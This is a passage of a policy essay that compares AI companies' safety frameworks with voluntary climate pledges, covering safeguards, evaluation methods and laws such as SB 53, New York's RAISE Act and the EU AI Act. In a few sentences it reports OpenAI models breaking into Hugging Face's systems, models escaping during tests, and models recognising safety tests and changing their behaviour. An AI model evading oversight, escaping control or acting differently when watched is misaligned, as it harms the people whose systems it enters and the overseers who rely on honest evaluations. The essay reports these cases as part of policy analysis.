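The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Those models reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI could hardly use the same defence for them. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes critics who believed the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI didn't answer that point directly, but said it was carrying out a review with outside advisers and would publish the results.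 Even the Midas Project's founder thought there was room for doubt, because the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones in the attack might not have been severe enough.

Most of these disputes are about what a company had promised rather than what it did.

### Which safeguards cost the companies something?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers meant to stop the model from helping people make biological weapons. The classifiers need what Anthropic calls a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate users. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. For example, employees now need a second person's approval to access model weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy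 the weights unnoticed.

Anthropic said it acted because it couldn't rule out that the model needed this protection, and its policy required stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. This is probably the best evidence that a framework made a difference, because the policy required Anthropic to act on unclear test results that would otherwise have given it an easy excuse to carry on as before.

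But Anthropic had other reasons to do much of this. Its model weights are among its most valuable assets, so it would want to protect them anyway, and it acknowledges that many of the new controls were already standard at other security-conscious companies. It reports that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range its policy had anticipated. But it doesn't give the earlier share, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy raised it. The limits on outgoing data look more like something Anthropic wouldn't have done otherwise, since it considered them unusual and experimental.

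Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its users. OpenAI treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave the same reason for treating its next major model, GPT-5, as High.

Competition to build such agents was growing at the time (Fortune, 2025), so extra safeguards could have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But OpenAI launched the product with the safeguards in place, and the decision helped its reputation. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's approach as industry-leading.

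OpenAI may also have been thinking about lawsuits. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. After Anthropic had put safeguards against biological weapons in place, OpenAI might have looked careless without them. In that case, Anthropic's framework, rather than OpenAI's, could deserve some of the credit. Anthropic lists similar classifiers at other companies among its policy's successes.

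OpenAI took another precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* again says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reserved some advanced capabilities for trusted users, added automated monitoring and offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

The Midas Project complained about this same release. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers but, according to its critics, left out safeguards against misbehaviour by the model. One explanation is that companies put more effort into precautions that outsiders can see. But OpenAI's own reading of its framework would also explain the difference, and this is only one release.

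The most disruptive case came in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training. The new monitoring was expensive. OpenAI's stated reason was that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

However, the Hugging Face break-in had happened only a month earlier. Axios describes growing scrutiny of OpenAI and its rivals after several models escaped during testing. Most companies in that position would probably have stopped to tighten their security even without a framework. EU law had also required large AI developers to have such a framework since August 2025, so OpenAI's promise was no longer purely voluntary.

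Anthropic's six-week release delay in November 2026, for which it cited inadequate classifiers, also gave rivals time they could have used to catch up. But nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. Its narrower remaining commitments may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may delay a release whenever it thinks it should, whatever its policy says. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when a serious incident would have been especially expensive.

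### Do frameworks just record what companies already do?

Sceptics think companies use frameworks to write down what they already do or were about to do anyway. Anthropic's history offers some support for this view. In February 2026, it said it had been able to put its 2025 safeguards in place alone and at "reasonable costs", but that the next set might be impossible without collective action. It kept the 2025 safeguards and dropped its promise to pause. GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. We would expect this pattern if a framework only recorded what a company was willing to do.

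Supporters of frameworks argue that it matters when a company decides on its safeguards. Just before a launch, the product is ready, rivals are close behind and every extra safeguard looks like a delay. If the company announced a safeguard a year earlier, someone has to justify leaving it out.

A framework can also give safety staff more influence within a company. Classifiers need work from engineers, customer support and outside cloud providers, all of whom have other priorities. Safety staff can point them to a published requirement instead of persuading each group separately. Anthropic says its policy helped by making the importance of safeguards clear as the company grew. The policy also lets employees report possible violations anonymously, and a broken rule is much easier to report than a general feeling that a launch is unwise.

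Some of the more convincing evidence that Anthropic took its policy seriously is its argument, recounted by GovAI, that the old policy had created a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A promise that everyone planned to ignore wouldn't have created this problem. The evidence is also rather awkward for Anthropic, because the incentive could have made its risk assessments less honest, and the company removed it by weakening the promise.

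Both views are probably partly right. Frameworks seem to have influenced when companies added affordable safeguards and how much internal support they got. There is much less evidence that frameworks have stopped a company from building or releasing a model it otherwise would have.

### How to estimate what companies would have done

Anthropic concluded in its February review that its policy "did incentivize" stronger safeguards, but that is the company's own judgment. The review, the White House study and SaferAI's grading of the frameworks don't include estimates of what companies would have done anyway.

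Companies adopted frameworks at different times, which makes a difference-in-differences test possible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by May 2024. According to Wildeford, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published theirs around the Paris summit in February 2025. Those five can serve as a comparison group for the period before they published.

Suppose researchers drew up a list of 20 safety practices, such as testing for biological risks before every major release, and checked how many each company followed on three dates. These averages are invented:

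| | January 2022 | July 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three early adopters | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Five later adopters | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The early adopters added seven practices after July 2023. But the later adopters added four over the same 18 months without a framework, which leaves an estimated effect of three:

(13 − 6) − (7 − 3) = 3

The early adopters were already improving faster before any company had a framework. They added two practices in the first 18 months, while the others added one. If that gap of one would have continued anyway, the estimate falls to two. So a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the frameworks with seven new practices, when they may have caused only two. (xAI didn't exist in January 2022, so researchers would have to leave it out of this last step.)

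Eight companies are very few for a test like this. To check whether the result could be chance, one could repeat the calculation for each of the 56 possible choices of three "early adopters" from the eight. By the usual 5% standard, the result would be significant only if the actual three produced the largest or second-largest effect. A modest effect could easily fail this test.

The estimate could also be too high, because more careful companies may have adopted frameworks first and might have pulled further ahead even without them. It would be too low if later adopters copied Anthropic's safeguards before publishing their own frameworks. The five later adopters had also promised at Seoul in May 2024 to write a framework, so some may have started changing their practices months before they published one.

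Researchers would need several kinds of data:

- Internal records of which practices each company followed on each date. Published documents aren't enough, because frameworks encourage companies to publish more, even if nothing else changes.
- The staff and computing power each company spent on safety before and after it adopted a framework.
- Planned and actual release dates, with the reasons for any delay written down at the time.
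- How capable each model was, since a company with weaker models has less need for safeguards.

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could collect some of this evidence if the companies agreed. The later adopters would also have to open their records, and they have less to gain from doing so.

A second test would compare how the same company guards against different risks. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity should push a company to guard against every serious harm, whereas a framework mainly adds pressure on the risks it covers. Anthropic's first classifiers under the 2025 safeguards covered only biological weapons, which is consistent with its framework having had an effect. But a biological attack is also one of the worst things a user could do with a model, so a company worried about its reputation might start there too.

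A more informative comparison would use a risk that one company added to its framework while another removed it. Manipulation is a good candidate because OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added it, and brought it back only in May 2026. If frameworks change what companies do, OpenAI's work on manipulation should have fallen behind Google DeepMind's while only Google DeepMind's framework covered it.

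## Are AI safety frameworks already turning into law?

AI safety frameworks are already turning into law for the largest developers. California has required them to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU has required them to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models since August 2025, and a code of practice describes what their frameworks should contain.

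The American laws mostly require a company to follow the safety framework it wrote for itself. A company can now be fined for breaking its commitments, which was never true under Keidanren's plan, but it can reduce this risk by promising less. EU law sets more of what a framework must contain.

### What the three laws require

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
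|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million a year | The same, for models that they develop, deploy or operate in New York | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| What they must publish | A framework, plus a risk summary with each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | Companies that sign the code send their framework to the EU's AI Office |
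| Must they follow their own text? | Yes | Yes | They must reduce serious risks whatever their text says |
| Who checks | State offices receive reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue | The AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
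| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

California's legislature based SB 53 on what companies were already doing. In the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, the legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks "an industry best practice" but finds that not all of them report enough. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including how the company sets its thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. A framework must also address the use of outside assessors, though a company could apparently meet this requirement by explaining that it uses none.

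A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release each new model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out a month late, which would have been hard to defend under this rule. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

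New York's law was originally tougher than California's, but before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she agreed with the legislature to bring the two closer together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

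Some differences from California's law remain. The final text from the New York State Senate requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten topics. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with the new office every two years and pay its running costs. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

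The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks, as the European Commission explains. Signing the code of practice is one way to show that they meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta still has to comply with the Act.

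The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of 10 billion, in dollars or euros, California's maximum for one violation would be 1 million, or about 53 minutes of revenue, while the EU's would be 300 million, or about 11 days of revenue. A Californian court would have to find 300 violations to match the EU's maximum, and nobody yet knows how it would count them.

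The EU also has stronger powers to investigate. Since August, the AI Office has been able to order a company to correct a problem (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It may not have enough staff to do so, since its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). But it moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the first months of enforcement will decide whether companies treat the code as serious rules or as a voluntary gesture.

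### Does enforcing a company's own words reward vague ones?

SB 53 requires companies to keep whatever promises they make, but leaves the content of those promises almost entirely up to them.

Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks may punish the wrong company. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months and once takes four, while another promises to test them "regularly" and takes eight. The first has broken its framework and could be fined, but the second probably hasn't broken its own, although it waited twice as long. The first company's lawyer would then advise it to replace the three-month deadline with a vaguer promise.

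There are already signs of this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. OpenAI answered one complaint, over GPT-5.3-Codex, by calling its own wording ambiguous, which is a useful defence under a law of this type.

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause. The law may not have influenced that decision, but the new version of the framework gives a prosecutor less to enforce.

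Other parts of SB 53 have the opposite effect. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and give a reason, although the law doesn't require a good one. The ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about its compliance, so it can't claim strict safeguards in public while relying on loose wording in court. The fines are also so small that avoiding them can't be worth much by itself. A company probably worries more about the publicity, or about a plaintiff using the violation as evidence in a larger lawsuit.

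Companies also have more than one document. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties but kept its Preparedness Framework. If companies put only their cautious promises in the legal document, SB 53 might not enforce the ambitious ones they make elsewhere. However, the statute broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that both documents count.

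There is still a reasonable case for starting with mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance within about a year of its first policy, and a legislature would have found it much harder to keep up. Disclosure also produces the kind of records that evaluators of the German declaration lacked.

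New York's law is of the same type, but its new office could make it harder for companies to stay vague. The office could enforce the law's "in detail" wording and use its rules to ask for more information.

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent auditor from January 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). According to DLA Piper (2026), no other American AI law requires third-party audits, and the auditor must get access to all necessary materials. Audits help when companies break clear promises but do much less about unclear ones, because an auditor will usually find that a company has kept a promise of "regular" testing.

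Of these jurisdictions, only the EU sets much of what a framework must contain. For example, Commitment 8 of the code requires a company to name who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. The company must describe these roles in its framework and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment in detail.

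But Commitment 8 is about how a company manages risk, and a well-organised company can still accept too much of it. The wording isn't always clear either, since the Commission published a report on how to interpret this one commitment. California law also sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

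### SB 53 in its first year

The main assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published in November. It describes SB 53 as a way for governments to avoid two risks, locking in bad rules by regulating too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and provide evidence that public bodies can use to check their claims and write better laws later.

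Singer and colleagues are sympathetic to the law but don't think it is enough. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list basic choices that are still open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have a stake in these choices.

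SB 53 currently provides less verification than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the law took effect that it had no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this. Companies send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the office has no power under the law to test a model or inspect a company.

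This is roughly how the first year went. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of another violation, this time over its Astra models. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint again came from a private watchdog reading public documents.

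SB 53 did not cover the biggest incident of the year, the Hugging Face break-in, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the statute, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can fail to meet any of these conditions. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. New York copied the definition, so it will have the same gap in January unless its new office adds reporting rules.

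California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company soon afterwards (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In the suit, he calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal doctrine than SB 53, and SB 53's $1 million cap doesn't apply to it. So far, the larger legal risk for a careless developer may come from general law.

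Californian politicians have also started to add checks. Moses describes two new laws, neither of which makes developers hire an auditor, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that audits are now compulsory. One law creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, whose findings a court may consider if someone later sues the developer. The other makes AI auditors register from 2029. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. Some of these would revive ideas from SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024.

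### Two new promises

While these laws were taking effect, companies kept making voluntary commitments. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the deal had no enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

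The deal has four parts, and the White House has since set deadlines for them. By 31 December, companies should have an internal safety team and a partnership with outside evaluators. By 31 January 2027, they should have internal controls on what their models can do and an independent committee to review compliance. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses these deadlines.

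This is formally a negotiated agreement between the companies and the government. But the German and British governments could offer to drop a planned tax or reduce an existing one, whereas Trump already opposed federal AI legislation, so the companies did not have to offer much to avoid it. A bargain like this is unlikely to get them to do anything expensive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation, while accepting that it leaves questions open.

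The Dumfries House Principles of December are harder to classify. King Charles invited AI companies to Scotland in the autumn, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted ten principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed. LaCasse reports that the companies promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. No government negotiated the text, so it is best classed as a unilateral commitment, even though the companies had help writing it. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

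The Joint Commitment at least has dates, so it would be easier to see if companies failed to meet it. But a company can meet the commitment to set up a safety team by renaming an existing team.

### How likely is a federal law?

Until November, the federal government was mostly trying to get rid of AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others. Members of Congress have also tried to override state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

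The November midterm elections may change that. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and LaCasse reports that lawmakers are bracing for new debates over AI safety. Agreement could still be hard to reach, as Congress was at an impasse over AI in September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive", according to Duball. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override the veto.

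Congress already has proposals to consider. The "Great American AI Act", a draft from one Democrat and one Republican, would have the federal government license the auditors that large developers must hire, according to DLA Piper. Bill Gates called for a separate AI regulator in early December, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also made proposals.

In Segerson and Miceli's model, what a firm offers to do voluntarily depends on how likely a law is and how much it would cost the firm. A federal law copied from SB 53 could lower that cost if it also cancelled the Illinois audits and New York's rule-making powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its critique of SB 53 with this possibility in mind. A company that supports "federal legislation" may therefore be asking for more regulation or for less, depending on whether the bill would override state law.

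### Why law came sooner than it did for climate plans

The AI laws came quickly compared with binding climate rules. California's governor signed SB 53 16 months after companies made their commitments in Seoul, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act three months later. The EU passed the AI Act in the same summer as the Seoul summit, after years of negotiation, so the frameworks can't have done much to delay it. European carmakers faced a binding limit 11 years after their promise, and Japanese industry faced compulsory emissions trading 29 years after its promise.

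Legislators probably passed the American laws because companies had already written most of what the laws now require. It is much easier to pass a law that makes leading companies keep doing what they say they do. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. None of the climate triggers fits very well. There was no treaty like Kyoto behind the American laws, and they passed before the year's most visible failures. The Hugging Face break-in, the lawsuit, Newsom's order and the White House deal all came later.

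That also makes the 11 years a slightly unfair comparison. The 2009 car law set a limit in grams and a fine for every gram above it, and no American AI law does anything similar. SB 53 is more like the monitoring system that the EU adopted for car emissions in 2000, although SB 53 also includes fines. That system came two years after the carmakers' promise and nine years before the limit.

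## Which lessons from climate plans carry over to AI, and which do not?

Climate plans are probably a good guide to how AI companies will set and check their own limits. Climate targets were easy to meet and monitoring revealed little because industries knew more about their own plans than the people checking those plans did, and AI companies have the same advantage. Climate plans are probably a poor guide to how much harm a weak limit could do, because the harm from AI is very different.

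There seems to be no published study that compares industry climate plans with AI safety frameworks, so the case for each lesson depends on whether the same mechanism operates in AI. The closest comparison is with oil companies, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report describes how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. It concludes that governments need independent assessments of risk, but doesn't suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Press Herald's *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023) compares AI commitments to the climate rivalry between the United States and China, which is between countries rather than industries.

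### Will AI companies promise only what they would do anyway?

An industry that writes its own target has good reasons to keep it close to business as usual. A tougher target costs money, and outsiders can't easily tell a tough target from a weak one. German cement makers, for example, promised little more than a continuation of their past trend.

AI companies have the same reasons as cement makers to promise only business-as-usual, but they know less about their own future. The cement makers had decades of fuel records. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, nobody knew what those safeguards would cost or how soon its models would need them. A company that doesn't know this can promise more than business-as-usual by accident. Anthropic later kept the safeguards it could afford and dropped its general promise to pause. So an AI framework may be ambitious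 at first and move towards business-as-usual as the costs become clear.

If that is right, then until at least the end of 2028, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will hold back a finished model for more than three months because of its framework while a rival sells a model of similar ability. Anthropic's delay in November lasted six weeks. A single delay of more than three months would be good evidence against this lesson, because it would be expensive and hard to explain as business as usual.

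### Will monitoring show whether frameworks work?

Without a baseline, RWI's monitoring in Germany could show that an industry had met its target but not that the declaration had helped.

*Voluntary agreements between government and business*, a review of 47 studies covering 36 agreements, found similar problems elsewhere. If the baseline is much earlier than the agreement, businesses can promise what they are already on track to achieve. The review also warns that participants may exaggerate an agreement's success to avoid stricter rules.

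AI companies have no agreed baseline either. For example, nobody has worked out how many of Anthropic's 2025 security controls it would have added without its policy. Evaluators are in a better position than RWI was, because some now work inside the companies. They could ask for old records and interview the people who decided on releases in 2022, before any framework existed, but nobody seems to have asked them to establish a baseline.

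By the end of 2028, after the first year of compulsory audits in Illinois, evaluators will probably have published many findings on whether companies followed their frameworks, but no estimate of what a company would have done without one. It would take only one willing company and a competent evaluator to prove this prediction wrong.

### Do threats and bargains work on AI companies?

In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm will do more voluntarily if a law is more likely or would cost it more. The climate evidence for this is mixed. German industry toughened its declaration twice under government pressure, but the comparison of 78 agreements found that even strict ones had almost no effect.

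AI companies face a real threat of regulation, which may be growing now that Democrats have won Congress. A bargain is also possible. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the industry's allies can't pass a federal law overriding state rules without safety advocates' votes, and the advocates can't pass enforceable rules if the industry blocks them. Relief from state laws could therefore be the kind of incentive that tax discounts were in Britain and Denmark.

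But the same threat may have less effect on AI companies because they compete so closely. A cement maker that did more than its rivals lost some money. Thomas points out that an AI company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would have funded its next model.

One solution is to punish companies that break their promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between AI developers who can choose whether to promise to act safely. In the model, these promises produce good outcomes if other developers or an institution punish those who break them, whereas punishing all risk-taking can do harm. California's SB 53 similarly fines companies that break their own frameworks, but it lets each company decide what to promise, while every promise in the model is a promise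 to act safely.

Suppose a federal bill requiring audits passes one house of Congress in 2027. If the threat of regulation leads AI companies to strengthen their voluntary frameworks, more of the six companies in the White House's Joint Commitment should add safeguards or outside checks to theirs in the six months after the vote than in the six months before. If that doesn't happen, this lesson from climate plans doesn't carry over.

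### Does it help that there are only a few companies?

The lesson that concentrated industries do better had the weakest support. Lu and colleagues found this pattern in Japanese industries, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The European carmakers were also a small group, but official reports didn't show which of them were falling behind, which suggests that the visibility of each company's progress matters more than the number of companies. But even separate targets for each company aren't enough if few people are watching. The media ignored almost every company that reported missing its 2020 climate target.

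AI companies are few and visible. Thomas expects an American regulator to supervise perhaps a dozen of them, while FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, oversees more than 3,000 firms. *Voluntary agreements between government and business* reports that only 22% of the member businesses in one Italian environmental agreement had heard of it. AI companies, by contrast, write their own frameworks, and watchdog groups read them closely. The review suggests that publicly naming a firm that performs badly can be an effective sanction.

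The disadvantage of having few companies is that each worries more about the others, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Steelmakers compete too, but none expects to lose the whole market by falling a few months behind.

Visibility will therefore probably make companies more open about missed promises without making the promises tougher. The Joint Commitment's deadlines of 31 December and 31 January offer an early test. All six companies should say publicly by the end of March 2027 whether they met them. If two or more say nothing, the group will have done about as badly as companies did on climate, where 31% had targets that "disappeared". Claims of success will be weaker evidence, because the pact lets companies define the scope of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) notes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

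### What would lead to a binding limit?

Governments adopted binding climate rules in response to both the failure of voluntary plans and a wider goal they had to meet, such as Kyoto Protocol targets in Europe or net zero in Japan.

An AI equivalent of the 2009 car law would forbid the release of any model above a set level of risk, even if the company's framework allowed it. No treaty calls for such a limit. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, wants a global agreement but does not say how to measure the limits or who would enforce them.

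An accident could be the trigger instead, though accidents don't always lead to rules. Bommasani and colleagues describe the Morris worm of 1988, a program that infected 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. The government prosecuted the student who wrote it, but the underlying security flaws remained. California has also responded to the Hugging Face break-in mainly through the courts so far.

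The climate pattern suggests that no American law before 2030 will set a maximum level of risk for releasing a model, unless one of two things happens first: an AI accident or attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or the United States signs an international agreement on AI limits. The new Congress could prove this wrong fairly soon.

### What if nobody can measure the danger?

Carbon dioxide can be measured in tonnes in any country, but dangerous AI capability has no agreed unit, and companies don't share a threshold for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. AI tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised safety tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their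 behaviour.

Vague thresholds make AI safety frameworks less likely to work than climate plans, because they are easier to meet and harder to check. The problem is smaller when a company treats a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, but the company still decides what counts as ruling it out.

### Why a good average record says less in AI

Climate damage builds up gradually. If an industry misses its emissions target by 10%, it does slightly more harm than planned and can make up for some of it later. The worst AI failures could happen suddenly and be impossible to reverse.

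Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dozen companies each release five major models a year and that every release carries a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of a year without a disaster would still be 55% (0.99 to the 60th power). Such a year would therefore be very weak evidence that the companies' frameworks were good enough, and even weaker evidence that they would be good enough the following year, when the models would be more capable.

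In AI, the least careful company also matters more than the average one. A free-rider on a climate plan adds only its own emissions, but a single AI company's mistake could cause a disaster by itself, even if the company isn't selfish. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning developers each judge independently whether a model is safe. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will mistakenly judge the model safe and release it.

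All this counts against relying on frameworks, but a sudden disaster would at least hurt the AI company that caused it, and the company might not survive. That gives it a reason to be careful that companies with climate plans lacked, since nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular cement works. This deterrent is limited because a company can't lose more than it owns, and Thomas argues that AI companies will therefore discount the threat of lawsuits.

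### Which safety measures pay for themselves?

Many energy savings are profitable, so a climate plan could achieve something just by getting companies to look for them. Some AI safety measures are profitable too, but often not the ones that matter most in a catastrophe. A rough sorting:

| Measure | Does it pay for the company? |
|---|---|
| Making models more reliable and better at following instructions | Yes, because customers notice |
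| Protecting model weights from ordinary criminals | Yes, because the weights are valuable |
| Monitoring models during training | Partly; it costs computing power but can prevent embarrassing incidents |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Partly; it annoys some legitimate users but lowers the risk of scandals and lawsuits |
| Protecting weights from the most capable governments | Probably not |
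| Basic safety research that rivals can copy | Usually not |
| Delaying a release | Rarely |

Trout's analysis supports the general pattern. Users can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, so the market rewards it. Companies have put a lot of work into refining safety methods that also improve their products, such as training models on human feedback. Trout suspects they underinvest in more exploratory safety research, because the company that pays for it can't keep all the benefits. Market pressure to prevent accidents is weakest when they are rare and severe and harm people other than the customer.

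Ordinary business incentives therefore do little to reinforce frameworks where the frameworks matter most, which makes them less promising than energy-saving plans. But their effects should be easier to identify, because a company's framework is a more plausible explanation for adopting a safeguard near the bottom of the table than for adopting a profitable measure.

### Can companies act faster than governments?

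Each AI company is responsible for its own framework, so it can't use an industry average to obscure its own performance, as carmakers did. This is a modest point in favour of frameworks. But a company can rewrite its promises without asking anyone else, while an industry federation usually has to persuade its members first.

Speed also helps frameworks in some ways. Factories replace their kilns and furnaces slowly, so even a sincere climate promise took a long time to carry out. An AI company can add a safeguard within months, and it can revise its framework faster than a legislature can revise a law. Thomas notes that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes for GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern version, and they think society has only a fraction of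 that time to settle the rules for AI.

But frequent revision makes AI safety frameworks harder to evaluate. Researchers had 17 years of results from the German declaration, while Anthropic's policy has had nine versions in about three years. By the time a study showed that one version had worked, the company might have replaced it several times.

Rules can change quickly under government oversight, so speed isn't a reason to leave companies to regulate themselves, either. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas wants a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies would write binding rules supervised by a federal agency.

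### Are aviation and nuclear power better comparisons?

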